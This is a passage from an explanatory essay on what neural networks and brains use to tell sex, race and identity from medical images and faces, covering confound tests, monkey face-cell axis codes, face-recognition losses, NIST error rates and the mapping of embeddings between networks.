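- **Build.** Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing.
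- **Disease.** The diagnoses attached to the X-rays gave at most 0.61. Among patients with no recorded finding, the networks did about as well as among everyone.
- **Breast tissue.** On mammograms, density and age together gave 0.61, while the network reached 0.81.
- **Bone.** Black patients have denser bones on average, and bone is bright in an X-ray. Cutting off the brightest values left the scores at 0.96 and 0.94.
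- **Everything together.** Age, sex, disease and build combined gave about 0.65.

These tests make it unlikely that any single item on the list explains the result. Gichoya and colleagues accept that the tests are less conclusive about combinations of items, and that some bone may have survived the cut. A network they trained on a set of patients with an equal distribution of diseases scored 0.75, which fits less well with their other results, and they don't discuss why in the main text.

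They couldn't find the signal in any one place either. In most cases, networks given a ninth of the image did nearly as well as with the whole. Networks also did better than chance on images shrunk to four pixels by four. They still performed well when the group filtered out the broad shapes and kept only fine detail, until the radiologists in the group couldn't tell that the image was an X-ray.

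### Accidental cues

A signal found throughout an image might come from how the image was made. Hospitals use different machines and settings, and if patients of different races tend to go to different hospitals, a network could learn to recognise the machine instead of race. Such accidental correlations are common in medical images. *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare* describes networks for detecting pneumonia that did far better on X-rays from the hospital systems they had trained on than on X-rays from another hospital.

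Gichoya and colleagues checked for this by training networks on images from a single hospital and from a single type of equipment. The networks still predicted race well, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation. Subtler versions remain possible, because staff using the same machine can position patients differently or choose different exposures.

A network can also reach the right answer by detecting some other characteristic. In the Kumejima data, 69 per cent of the men and 15 per cent of the women smoked, so a program that could tell the sexes apart perfectly and called every man a smoker and every woman a non-smoker would be right about 77 per cent of the time, without detecting any effect of tobacco. Yamashita and colleagues found that smokers had more masculine retinas than non-smokers, but the difference disappeared when they looked at men and women separately.

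*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* argues that networks predict race indirectly in this way from ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly. The experiments suggested that the networks were predicting other characteristics that differed between the racial groups in the data and inferring race from those. This explanation doesn't automatically apply to chest X-rays, where race prediction did transfer and the characteristics that Gichoya's group measured were too weakly related to race to explain the scores.

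### What is left over, and how to find out

An accident of one dataset is the least likely explanation for the networks' success at telling sex from the retina. The clinicians' network did almost as well on healthy eyes at the second clinic as on its own test set, although the cameras there came from the same maker. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) matched men and women with diabetic eye disease for age, ethnicity, severity and blood sugar, which removed several other cues the networks could have used. Their networks still scored 0.72 and 0.75 after training on just 2,071 photographs.

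Testing the networks on photographs from new clinics doesn't reveal every accidental cue, though. Ophthalmologists have half-jokingly suggested that the networks detect traces of mascara, which women wear in every clinic. To rule that out, someone would have to photograph the same eyes with and without it.

Dieck and colleagues tested one cue the network might have been using. In each cell of a woman with two X chromosomes, one X is switched off at random, which might leave a patchwork in the retina that men lack. People with Turner syndrome are female but have only one X chromosome, so they should lack the patchwork too. If the network relied on the patchwork, it should have classified them as male. It classified 33 of 36 as female, so the researchers dropped the idea.

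The remaining cues may simply be numerous and weak. Suppose that men and women differ on each of *k* cues by the same amount *d*, measured in standard deviations, and that the cues follow bell curves and are independent of one another. The best possible judge who combines them all will have

AUROC = Φ(*d*√*k* / √2)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For the number of vessel branches, *d* was about 0.27. One cue of that strength gives 0.58, sixteen give 0.78, and a hundred give 0.97. Real features of the retina overlap, so it would take more of them than this. But the calculation shows that the best networks need not have found any striking difference that doctors overlooked. It would also explain why a short lesson gets people only part of the way, since nobody can weigh a hundred slight differences by eye.

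Alternatively, the networks may use cues that people can't see, as researchers have found in classifiers of everyday photographs. The clinicians' network was right on 77 per cent of photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade, so it doesn't depend on the clear view that a doctor needs. The X-rays with only fine detail left are stronger evidence that networks use such cues to recognise race.

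Researchers could separate these two explanations by exaggerating a suspected cue until people can see it, then testing whether they can use it. If there is one strong but invisible cue, their scores should rise sharply. If there are many weak ones, exaggerating any single cue should help only a little, and removing it should barely affect the network's accuracy.

The removal half of this test has been partly tried. Dieck and colleagues processed their photographs in a way that evened out colour, which made the angles between vessels easier to see but weakened the colour differences that the Japanese group had measured. The network's answers for processed and unprocessed photographs overlapped little. This suggests that colour carries real information about sex, and that the cues a network relies on depend on how researchers prepared its photographs. The heat maps in the 2025 diabetes study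 also suggest that the cues can vary. In healthy eyes they highlighted similar areas for both sexes, but in diabetic eyes they highlighted the macula for women and the disc and outer vessels for men. If networks that do the same job can rely on different cues, there may be no single rule to extract.

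## How people and monkeys recognise faces

Almost everyone is an expert at recognising faces, whereas nobody could tell a man's retina from a woman's until researchers trained neural networks to do it. *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* cites an estimate that people know about 5,000 faces on average. Yet, like chick sexers, they have trouble explaining how they tell one from another.

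Polanyi started *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", and his first example was recognising a face. We can recognise a face we know among a million others, he wrote, but we usually can't tell how we do it.

Polanyi wrote "usually" and "most" to allow for exceptions, and he went on to discuss one. The police had recently begun to collect pictures of noses, mouths and other features. A witness could pick out the ones she remembered, and an officer could assemble them into a reasonable likeness. So witnesses can communicate much of what they know about a face if they have a better means than words. Polanyi replied that the witness already knew more than she could tell before anyone showed her the pictures, and that she can't explain how she matches the features she remembers with the printed ones.

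Whether the claim is true therefore depends on what counts as telling. *tacit knowledge* (2020), a philosopher's essay on Polanyi, suggests approaching tacit knowledge negatively, as whatever isn't "tellable" on some suitable understanding of that word. If pointing at a picture counts as telling, people can tell a good deal of what they know about faces.

Polanyi also tried to explain why people can't say how they recognise a face. In a 1962 article, he argued that we rely on our awareness of a thing's parts to attend to the whole, and that a part loses its meaning when we turn our full attention to it. On this view, someone who recognises a friend relies on the friend's nose and mouth without attending to either. Polanyi thought all knowing followed this pattern, so he did not oppose general theories. Preston (2022) argues that not all knowing follows it, because the theory works better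 for some of Polanyi's examples than for others.

### How much a witness can tell

Psychologists have since tested how well witnesses can reproduce a face from memory. Charlie Frowd's group in Britain compared a standard police system, in which witnesses choose individual features, with EvoFIT, which the group had developed. EvoFIT shows the witness screens of whole faces. She picks the ones that look most like the person she saw, and the program combines them into a new set, over several rounds. In an experiment the group reported in 2010, witnesses made their composites two days after seeing a face. People who knew the faces correctly named 4.2 per cent of the composites made from features and 24.5 per cent of those made with EvoFIT.

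This suggests that people know much more about a face than they can convey by choosing its parts. But some of the improvement may have come from other features of this version of EvoFIT, which blurred the outer parts of the face and let witnesses adjust qualities such as age and masculinity. Witnesses had also presumably forgotten some of the missing 75 per cent, so that figure doesn't measure how much they knew but couldn't convey.

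If Polanyi was right about attention, describing a face might even make it harder to recognise later. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported such an effect in 1990. People watched a video of a bank robbery, then either described the robber or listed American states and their capitals. Those who described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. A large group of laboratories repeated the experiment in 2014 and found a difference of 4 points when people wrote the description immediately after the video, and 16 points when they wrote it 20 minutes later.

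The effect is real, but its size depends on timing, and Polanyi's account doesn't explain why 20 minutes should matter. The people who described the face may also have become more reluctant to choose anyone, which would lower their score even if their memory of the face was intact.

### Faces as points

A face that people can't describe in words can still be described in numbers. The psychologist Tim Valentine proposed in 1991 that people represent each face as a point in a space with many dimensions. One dimension might be the distance between the eyes and another the width of the mouth, though the dimensions need not have names. The average face is at the origin, and each coordinate measures how far a face is from the average along one dimension.

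A face's distinctiveness is then its distance from the average. For a face with coordinates *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on,

distinctiveness = √(*f*₁² + *f*₂² + … + *f*ₙ²)

With two dimensions, a face at (3, 4) is 5 units from the average face at the origin. A caricaturist who doubles everything unusual about it moves it to (6, 8), which is 10 units away in the same direction. Most faces are fairly ordinary, so they crowd together near the origin and are easy to confuse. A face far from the origin has few neighbours it could be confused with.

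According to *What happens to our representation of identity as familiar faces age?*, the model explains several known effects, including why people are better at recognising distinctive faces, caricatures and faces of their own race. But it leaves out familiarity and how different one person can look from one day to the next. Valentine's proposal was also about psychology and didn't specify what any brain cell does.

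### A cell that measures one direction

Macaque monkeys have several small regions in the temporal lobe, called face patches, where many cells respond more strongly to faces than to other things. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, recorded from cells in these patches and found a simple relation between a face's position in a face space and how fast a cell fires.

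They first built a space with 50 dimensions. As The Scientist's *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces* explains, half of these described the face's shape, such as eye height and face width, and half its appearance, such as skin texture. Chang and Tsao used the space to generate 2,000 faces, which they showed to monkeys. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives the equation for the result:

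*r* = **c**·**f** + *c*₀

Here *r* is the cell's response, **f** is the list of the face's coordinates, **c** is the list of the cell's weights, and *c*₀ is a constant. The dot stands for the same weighted sum that a unit in a neural network computes before any cut-off at zero. The weights **c** define a direction in the space, which researchers call the cell's preferred axis, and the cell's firing rate depends on how far along that axis a face lies.

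Suppose the space has only two dimensions. Cell A has the weights (3, 4), cell B has the weights (4, −3), and both fire 20 times a second for the average face.

| Face | Coordinates | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (0, 0) | 20 | 20 |
| P | (2, 1) | 3×2 + 4×1 + 20 = 30 | 4×2 − 3×1 + 20 = 25 |
| Q | (−2, 4) | 3×(−2) + 4×4 + 20 = 30 | 4×(−2) − 3×4 + 20 = 0 |

Cell A responds identically to P and Q, even though they are 5 units apart and look quite different. The step from P to Q is at right angles to the cell's axis, and changes in that direction don't affect its response. Chang and Tsao tested this prediction by constructing faces that looked drastically different but should have produced the same response in a given cell, and the cell did respond to them in the same way. This counts against the idea that each face cell stands for a particular person, because such a cell would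 fire most for one face and less for any face that differed from it in any direction.

Identifying a face takes more than one cell. If cell A fires 30 times a second and cell B 25, then 3*f*₁ + 4*f*₂ = 10 and 4*f*₁ − 3*f*₂ = 5, and the only solution is (2, 1), which is face P. With 50 dimensions, one would need at least 50 cells, and in practice more, because firing is noisy. Science News' *Brains encode faces piece by piece* reports that Chang and Tsao used 205 cells, and that the computer's reconstructions looked almost exactly like the faces the monkeys had seen.

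The equation fits on one line, so in one sense this is a surveyable account. But each cell has its own weights, which makes 10,250 numbers for 205 cells and 50 dimensions. Nobody could hold all of these in mind or use them to recognise a friend.

The code is also relevant to whether people recognise a face by its parts or as a whole, because in a weighted sum, changing the eyes has the same effect whatever the mouth is like. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* describes a direct test, in which researchers swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between pictures of monkeys. Cells in two of the patches responded mainly to individual features and hardly at all to particular combinations. People, however, are best at distinguishing parts of a face, such as noses, when they see them within a whole, upright face. Either human brains differ from monkey brains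 in this respect, or the sense of the whole face arises outside these patches.

### Does the code explain recognition?

Bruno Rossion and Jessica Taubert (2017) thought the claims for the axis code went much too far. In a commentary with the same title as Chang and Tsao's paper, they said that nobody had seriously believed in one cell per face, and that a 1992 study had already found that similar faces produce similar patterns across cells. They also complained that Chang and Tsao never said what result would count as a failure, and asked whether face cells would also fit a 50-dimensional space built from pictures of round fruit.

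Rossion and Taubert's main objection was that a computer may be able to extract a face's identity from cells that the monkey uses for something else. They compared this with reconstructing spoken words from a monkey's auditory cortex, which would reveal little about how people understand language. Macaques need hundreds of trials to learn to tell individual monkeys apart by face, and do worse again when the experimenter switches to new photographs. Turning a face upside down, which greatly impairs human recognition, seems to make little difference to them. When surgeons removed the region of monkey cortex that contains most of the face patches, the monkeys became only slightly worse at recognising individual faces, though much worse at judging where someone was looking.

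This is a serious objection to treating the axis code as a theory of how people recognise each other, but it doesn't affect the finding about how the cells respond. Cao, Zhang and colleagues have since found a similar code in people (*Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, 2026). They showed 500 photographs from 50 categories to 14 patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In the fusiform gyrus, a region that matters for human face recognition and that monkeys lack, just over 40 per cent of the electrodes that responded to pictures recorded activity that followed an axis code. But each electrode picked up a population of cells, and the patients looked at many kinds of object, so the study doesn't show how the human brain tells one face from another.

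### A code that changes within a tenth of a second

Several studies had suggested that face cells and other cells all measure directions in the same space. Researchers passed photographs of faces and objects through a network trained to classify everyday things and used its embeddings as coordinates. They could then predict cells' responses fairly well throughout the inferotemporal cortex, the part of the temporal lobe that contains the face patches. Face cells seemed to be ordinary cells in this system, with axes that pointed towards faces. If so, a single equation might describe how cells respond to tables, dogs and friends.

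Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, tested this idea on three macaques. The main stimuli were 1,525 photographs of human faces and 1,392 of other objects, each shown for 150 milliseconds. The group ran the photographs through the classifier AlexNet and reduced its embeddings to 60 dimensions. For each face cell, they calculated one preferred axis from its responses to objects and another from its responses to faces. If the cell uses one code for everything, the two axes should match.

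They didn't. The object axes nearly all pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, so the more face-like an object was, the more these cells fired. The face axes pointed in all sorts of directions. A cell's face axis explained none of the variation in its responses to objects, and its object axis explained none of the variation in its responses to faces. (This partly answers the complaint about fruit, because it shows that an axis fitted to one set of pictures can fail on another.)

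Shi and colleagues divided the responses into 20-millisecond slices and found that the face and object axes agreed between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The face axes then changed within less than 20 milliseconds, while the object axes stayed the same. In 62 per cent of cells in one face patch and 57 per cent in another, the face axis clearly reversed direction along the two main dimensions of the space. A cell that had fired more for the most face-like faces now fired more for the least face-like ones. Many cells also began to respond to finer differences, such as the spacing of the eyes or the shape of the chin.

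Shi and colleagues interpret the first stage as detecting a face and the second as identifying whose it is. The features all faces share help only with detection. To check this interpretation, they reconstructed faces from the cells' activity and had another network match each reconstruction to the right person. Early activity gave better results with only a few cells, but later activity did better with many, as one would expect if later activity carries many small differences instead of a few large ones. Decoders trained on activity from one stage failed completely on activity from the other.

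A strong response is not enough to trigger the switch. Pictures of animal bodies with no visible face made the cells fire more than some faces did, but didn't change the axes. Some degraded pictures of faces changed the axes despite producing weak responses. The switch also occurred for monkey faces, varied for dogs' faces, and was weaker for objects that only look as if they have a face.

A single code for faces and objects holds up well for the first tenth of a second. After that, a cell's response to a face depends on a second set of weights, which nobody could have worked out from its responses to objects. A general theory may still be possible, but it would have to include both sets of weights and a rule for switching from one to the other. Many cells outside the face patches also changed their axes for the pictures they responded to most, though less strongly and less consistently,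 so Shi and colleagues suggest that switching may be common in this part of the brain. If they are right, the general part of the theory is a procedure in which the brain first detects the category using features that apply to all objects, then compares its members using features that suit that category. Researchers would still have to measure the second set of features for each category separately, and nobody knows how many categories have one.

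The choice of coordinates matters too. Shioya, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of facial features and surface quality in monkey area TE*, found that AlexNet and similar networks give surface texture more weight, relative to expression and identity, than monkey cells do. To guard against this, Shi's group repeated the analysis with a different network, trained on faces, and got similar results. But their monkeys only had to look at the pictures, so the recordings can't show whether monkeys use the later code to tell individuals apart, which Rossion and Taubert doubt. One piece of evidence against that doubt, cited by Shi and colleagues, is that stimulating face patches distorts how faces look but not how other objects look.

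### Each face varies in its own way

People who are good at recognising familiar faces can be poor at recognising unfamiliar ones, although a code that works for any face suggests they should be good with all of them. Jenkins and colleagues (2011) gave British volunteers 40 photographs, 20 each of two Dutch television celebrities, and asked them to group the pictures by person. On average, they made nine piles. Nearly all the Dutch volunteers, who knew the faces, made two.

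The British volunteers rarely put both celebrities in one pile, so they could tell different people apart, but they failed to see that very different photographs showed the same person. *The Role of Within-Person Variability in Forming Stable Face Representations* (Andrews and Burton, 2013) reports a similar result, with 7.5 piles. Even when people compare two good photographs of strangers side by side, with no time limit, they typically misjudge 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs.

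Burton, Kramer and colleagues (2016), in *Identity from variation*, conclude that people are experts only on the particular faces they have learned, not on faces in general. They propose that people learn how each face varies, and that each varies in its own way. They argue against an older theory that learning a face means picking out something constant about it, such as the distances between its features. Nobody has found such a constant, they say, because every measurement tried, from skin tone to the distance between the eyes, changes from one photograph of a person to the next.

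They tested the second half of this proposal on ten Hollywood actors, five men and five women, using 35 photographs of each from an internet search. They marked 82 points on each face to record its shape, and stored its colours separately. Then they applied principal component analysis to 30 photographs of one actor. This method finds the direction in which a set of pictures varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are called components. Adding the right amount of each component to the actor's average face gives an approximation of any picture.

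For every actor, the first three components of shape seemed to describe turning or tilting the head. A later component might describe a smile in one actor and a change of make-up in another, and even when two actors had a smile component, their smiles changed the face differently.

The main test used the five photographs of each actor that had been left out. Burton and colleagues rebuilt each photograph once from the actor's own components and once from those of the other four actors of the same sex. The actor's own components always gave a smaller error. They had an advantage even when Burton and colleagues used only the first component, which reflected the turning of the head, because turning changes photographs of different faces in different ways. When the head turns by ten degrees, a long nose moves further across the photograph than a short one and casts a different shadow.

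To check whether the differences came from the particular photographs rather than the people, the group split 90 pictures of Tom Cruise at random into three sets and analysed each separately. The components from the three sets were very similar.

Someone who has learned 5,000 faces still has to learn the next one by seeing it, because she has no principle that would let her recognise that person in every light and mood. Of all the findings about faces, this comes closest to what a particularist would predict. *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia using multiple different images* lists several later studies in which people learned a new face better from varied pictures of it, as Burton's group had predicted.

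The argument has limits, though, because Burton and colleagues compared each actor's components only with those of other individuals, one at a time. Components drawn from thousands of people together might have captured every actor's variation fairly well. Networks that recognise strangers from embeddings depend on something like this. Some knowledge also clearly carries over to unfamiliar faces, since people can read a stranger's expression and are right at least 70 per cent of the time when they match photographs of strangers. *Identity in the spotlight* describes two current accounts of face recognition. One emphasises learned variation, and the other emphasises sensitivity to how the features are arranged, which could apply to any face.

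Burton and colleagues also acknowledge a circularity. To learn how a friend's face varies, a viewer has to know that the views are all of the same friend. They suggest that context often provides this knowledge, as when a face turns, smiles and moves in and out of shadow during a conversation and the viewer knows it is still the same person.

### Where a picture lies, and whose it is

Chang and Tsao found one set of axes that worked for 2,000 faces, while Burton's group found that each person's face needs its own set. These findings are compatible because Chang and Tsao described how cells register where the face in view falls on the axes, and Burton's group asked which positions belong to the same person.

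In the two-dimensional example, suppose Ruth's photographs average (0, 0). She changes her make-up a lot, so they have a standard deviation of 3 on the first dimension, but only 0.5 on the second. Clare's photographs average (3, 2), with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each dimension. A new photograph lies at (3, 0). It is 2 units from Clare's average and 3 from Ruth's, so a stranger who knew only the averages would say it was Clare. But anyone who knew both women would say it was Ruth, because the photograph is only one standard deviation from her average on the first dimension, which is ordinary for her, while it is four from Clare's on the second, which would be very unusual.

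Cell A would fire 29 times a second and cell B 32 times a second for this photograph, whoever it showed. We can calculate the point (3, 0) from those rates, but we couldn't work out how much Ruth's appearance varies even if we knew everything about the two cells. A viewer can learn that only by seeing her or pictures of her.

Burton and colleagues go further than this example, holding that the dimensions themselves differ between people, not just the range along shared ones. Mathematically, the contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because a direction in which one person's pictures vary is also a direction in the larger space of all possible pictures. A shared space with enough dimensions can represent the ways each person's pictures vary, but the space alone doesn't specify whose pictures vary in which ways.

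The brain must make that connection somewhere. *Simple and complex cells revisited* describes cells in the medial temporal lobe, an area important for memory, that fire for very different pictures of one person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston, and in some cases for her written name. In Cao and colleagues' patients, cells in this part of the brain responded to particular regions of the space defined by the visual cortex, rather than varying their response along a direction across it. A region could contain all the pictures of Ruth. But the regions in that study grouped objects that were alike in looks or meaning, and a written name looks nothing like a face, so cells that respond to both must also depend on what a person has learned about who is who.

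Familiarity affects the face patches as well. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* notes that researchers had tested the axis code only with faces the monkeys didn't know. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier report that familiar stimuli, too, make the axes change late in the response. So the weights that describe a cell's response to unfamiliar faces may not describe its response to familiar ones.

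## How trained networks recognise faces

Researchers who study face recognition in monkeys or people have to infer how it works from neural recordings and subjects' mistakes. With a trained network, they can inspect every number in it, and they know what its developers trained it to do. Face networks are also a hard test for general theories because they have to work for strangers. An airport gate, for example, compares a traveller with her passport photograph, although she was probably not in the training set. Face networks therefore output embeddings instead of names.

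### Training on photographs in threes

*Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) credits the success of face networks to three innovations. Engineers first trained networks to place photographs of one person close together, then to compare photographs in threes, and then to measure angles between embeddings.

FaceNet, which researchers at Google published in 2015, learned from threes, or triplets. A triplet has an anchor (a photograph of Ruth, say), a positive (another photograph of Ruth) and a negative (a photograph of Clare). If their embeddings are *a*, *p* and *n*, the training program tries to reduce this error, called the triplet loss:

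loss = max(0, |*a* − *p*|² − |*a* − *n*|² + α)

Here |*a* − *p*| is the distance between the two photographs of Ruth, |*a* − *n*| is the distance from the anchor to Clare, and α is a margin, which FaceNet sets at 0.2. The loss is zero only when the squared distance to Clare exceeds the squared distance to Ruth's other photograph by at least α.

Suppose embeddings have just two numbers, the anchor is at (1, 0), Ruth's other photograph is at (0.6, 0.8) and Clare's is at (0.8, −0.6). The squared distances are 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8 for Ruth's and 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4 for Clare's. Clare's photograph is closer to the anchor, and the loss is 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Training adjusts the weights, which might move Ruth's photograph to (0.8, 0.6) and Clare's to (0.6, −0.8). The squared distances are now 0.4 and 0.8. Since 0.4 − 0.8 + 0.2 is negative, the loss is zero, and this triplet causes no further changes.

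Most random triplets reach zero early, because most people don't look much alike, so FaceNet's developers had to search for difficult ones. ArcFace, published in 2019, avoids the search by giving each person in the training set a reference direction, which training adjusts along with the weights. For a photograph of person *y*, the loss is

loss = −log [ e^(*s* cos(θ_y + *m*)) / (e^(*s* cos(θ_y + *m*)) + Σ e^(*s* cos θ_j)) ]

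where θ_y is the angle between the embedding and *y*'s direction, θ_j is the angle to the direction of another person *j*, the sum covers everyone except *y*, and *s* is a fixed scale. The loss is close to zero when the embedding points much more towards the right person than towards anyone else. The margin *m*, usually half a radian or about 29 degrees, makes this harder to achieve. If a photograph of Ruth lies 40 degrees from her direction and 60 degrees from Clare's, the formula treats the first angle as 69 degrees, so the loss stays high even though Ruth is already the nearer of the two.

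After training, engineers discard the reference directions, because the system will have to deal with new people. To compare two photographs, they use the cosine of the angle between the embeddings *a* and *b*, which Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, write as

similarity = *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Leroy and colleagues measured it on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of news photographs. For one ArcFace network, the similarity averaged 0.71 between photographs of the same person and almost exactly 0 between photographs of different people. The program classifies two photographs as the same person when their similarity is above a threshold an engineer has chosen.

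### Where the errors come from

*Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two error rates. The false match rate is the share of image pairs showing different people that a program accepts as a match, and the false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that it rejects. Raising the threshold for accepting a pair lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so both are needed to judge a program's accuracy.

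*SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) tested four networks on LFW, setting each network's threshold to give a false match rate of 1 per cent. Their false non-match rates were between 0.20 and 0.33 per cent. People do much worse at matching photographs of strangers, though researchers tested them on different photographs.

This result counts against the strongest reading of the claim by Burton's group that people have to learn each face separately. A face network applies the same weights and threshold to everybody, so if it rarely misses a match, different people's faces must vary in similar enough ways for experience with some to carry over to others. However, training sets collected from the web may include some of the famous people in LFW, which would make the networks look better at recognising strangers than they are.

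NIST avoids most of this problem by using official photographs in its continuing evaluation of algorithms that developers submit. It ranks the algorithms separately for different conditions, and an algorithm's rank can change considerably from one condition to another. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* covers the March 2026 edition, in which a new algorithm from the company ROC had the fourth-lowest false non-match rate on pairs of police mugshots. The algorithm stayed in the top ten for mugshots taken at least 12 years apart and for border photographs compared with ones from a kiosk, but came 14th when the head was turned by 45 degrees or more. Zhang and Günther list turned heads, poor image quality and covered faces among the conditions that make face networks less accurate. NIST (2022) also tested algorithms on twins, whose photographs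 can lie close together although they show different people.

A false match rate of 1 per cent is also far too high for searching a large collection. If police compared one face with 100,000 others at that rate, they could expect about 1,000 false matches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that involved misidentification by face recognition. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although footage showed that the suspect was not. The article also says that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Regulators found higher rates of false matches in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology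 in its stores for five years.

### Attributes that nobody trained for

Leroy and colleagues found that face networks arrange people by attributes that have names, even though neither loss has a term for sex, age or hair. Both losses require only that each person's photographs be close together and far from everyone else's, so any arrangement that keeps people far enough apart would satisfy them.

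The study used photographs of 1,965 celebrities, about 30 of each, from CelebA, a collection with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes such as "male", "bald" and "smiling". It tested five networks: FaceNet, AdaFace, SphereFaceR and two versions of ArcFace. For each attribute, it used at most one photograph per person with each label, and measured the distances between faces with the same label and between faces with different labels. If an attribute such as baldness made no difference to where a network placed faces, the two sets of distances would have the same distribution.

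They compared the distributions using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. Suppose that 50 per cent of same-label pairs lie within some distance of each other, but only 30 per cent of different-label pairs do. The gap at that distance is 0.2, and the statistic is the largest such gap at any distance. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

For a large majority of attributes, the difference was too large to explain by chance. But every statistic was well below 1, so people who share an attribute don't form a separate cluster the way photographs of one person do.

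Leroy and colleagues then asked which attributes mattered most. They measured how much each attribute varies between photographs of the same person by its entropy:

*H* = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

where *q* is the share of the person's photographs that have the attribute. A woman who smiles in half of her photographs has an entropy of 1 for "smiling", and a man who is bald in all of his has an entropy of 0 for "bald". In all five networks, attributes with a lower average entropy had a larger effect on distances, with correlations between −0.57 and −0.66. The networks thus arrange people more by lasting attributes, which help to identify someone, than by passing ones. The 40 attributes overlap, however. Moustaches and lipstick both go with sex, so one large difference between faces may have counted several times.

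A network's embeddings of one person's photographs also have some order. Leroy and colleagues generated faces, gradually changed one attribute of each, such as age or lighting, and recorded which way the embedding moved. If a change moves neighbouring embeddings in the same direction, the network encodes that attribute. If the directions are disordered, the network has largely learned to ignore it. The three networks they tested ignored contrast and lighting the most, and head angle and age the least. So a face network can often match photographs taken years apart even though its embeddings still reflect the difference in age.

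A network might encode an attribute in one unit (one of the numbers in the embedding) or across many. In 2021, Connie Parde and colleagues studied this in a network trained on faces. A random 3 per cent of the units was enough to identify people accurately, and every unit carried some information about identity. Predicting sex or viewpoint took many units together. Each unit mixed all three kinds of information, so labelling units one by one would not reveal what an embedding contains. Researchers have since looked for directions in the embedding that combine many units, much as each face cell in a monkey responds to one direction in a face space.

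### Translating between networks

Two separately trained networks give the same photograph different embeddings. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) asked in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* whether the networks represent faces differently or only use different coordinates.

Suppose network A places Ruth at (1, 0) and Clare at (0.6, 0.8), while network B places Ruth at (0, 1) and Clare at (−0.8, 0.6). In both networks, the similarity between the two women's embeddings is 0.6. But if a program compares A's embedding of Clare with B's embeddings, the closest match is Ruth, with a similarity of 0.8, while the similarity to Clare is 0. Rotating A's points 90 degrees counterclockwise makes them match B's exactly.

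Rubab and colleagues fitted maps between networks using 70 per cent of the people in a collection, then tested them on the rest. The strictest maps allowed only rotations and reflections. Others allowed any linear map, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, so they could also stretch the space. The program took the first network's embedding of a photograph and searched for the closest embedding from the second network. From ArcFace to AdaFace on LFW, its first choice showed the right person 0.2 per cent of the time without a map and 99.6 per cent after a rotation. On average, linear maps raised the figure to 97 per cent for face networks and 71 per cent for general-purpose networks not trained to recognise faces.

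These figures may overstate the program's accuracy. The embeddings it searched seem to have included the second network's version of the same photograph, so it could have succeeded by matching a picture to itself. Scores were lower when the program had to decide whether two embeddings represented the same person. At a false match rate of 1 per cent, it accepted 97 per cent of same-person pairs on LFW after mapping between face networks, but only 64 per cent on a collection called CFP. For general-purpose networks, it accepted between 22 and 32 per cent, depending on the collection.

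Rubab and colleagues think that the networks have learned roughly the same structure and represent it in different coordinates. The success of rotations is good evidence for this, because a rotation leaves every distance unchanged and so can align two networks only if they already place largely the same faces close together. But the match isn't complete, since a map from one network to another often worked much better than the map back, by about 16 percentage points on average. If the spaces were rotated copies of each other, both directions would work equally well.

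The networks may also agree because they were trained on similar photographs. ArcFace and another face network, KPRPE, were trained on one collection, and AdaFace and MagFace on another. Each pair of face networks in the main results included one from each collection, which makes their agreement more impressive. But both collections came from the web, where the same famous people tend to appear. The general-purpose networks had more varied training and agreed less, though their training also differed in other ways. To measure the effect of shared data, someone could train two copies of the same network on entirely different people, from different countries, and see how well a rotation aligned them.

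### Searching, drawing and naming

If a linear map can carry embeddings from one face network to another, perhaps it can also carry them to a network that deals with words. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures with captions, so that the embedding of a picture lies close to the embedding of a text that describes it. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, looked for the matrix *W* that makes this sum as small as possible:

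Σ |(*a*ᵢ − μ_a)*W* − (*c*ᵢ − μ_c)|²

Here *a*ᵢ is the face network's embedding of photograph *i*, *c*ᵢ is CLIP's embedding of the same photograph, and μ_a and μ_c are the average embeddings. Fitting *W* takes a few seconds and uses no names or descriptions. Rubab and colleagues then mapped the embeddings of new photographs and gave them to programs made for CLIP.

The first program searched a collection for descriptions such as "a smiling young woman with blond hair". The second, a picture generator, drew a face from each embedding. The third compared each embedding with CLIP's embeddings of 500 celebrity names and chose the closest name. For comparison, each task was also tried with unmapped embeddings, a random matrix in place of *W*, and CLIP's own embeddings of the photographs.

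| Task | Unmapped or random | Best face network, mapped | CLIP's own embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
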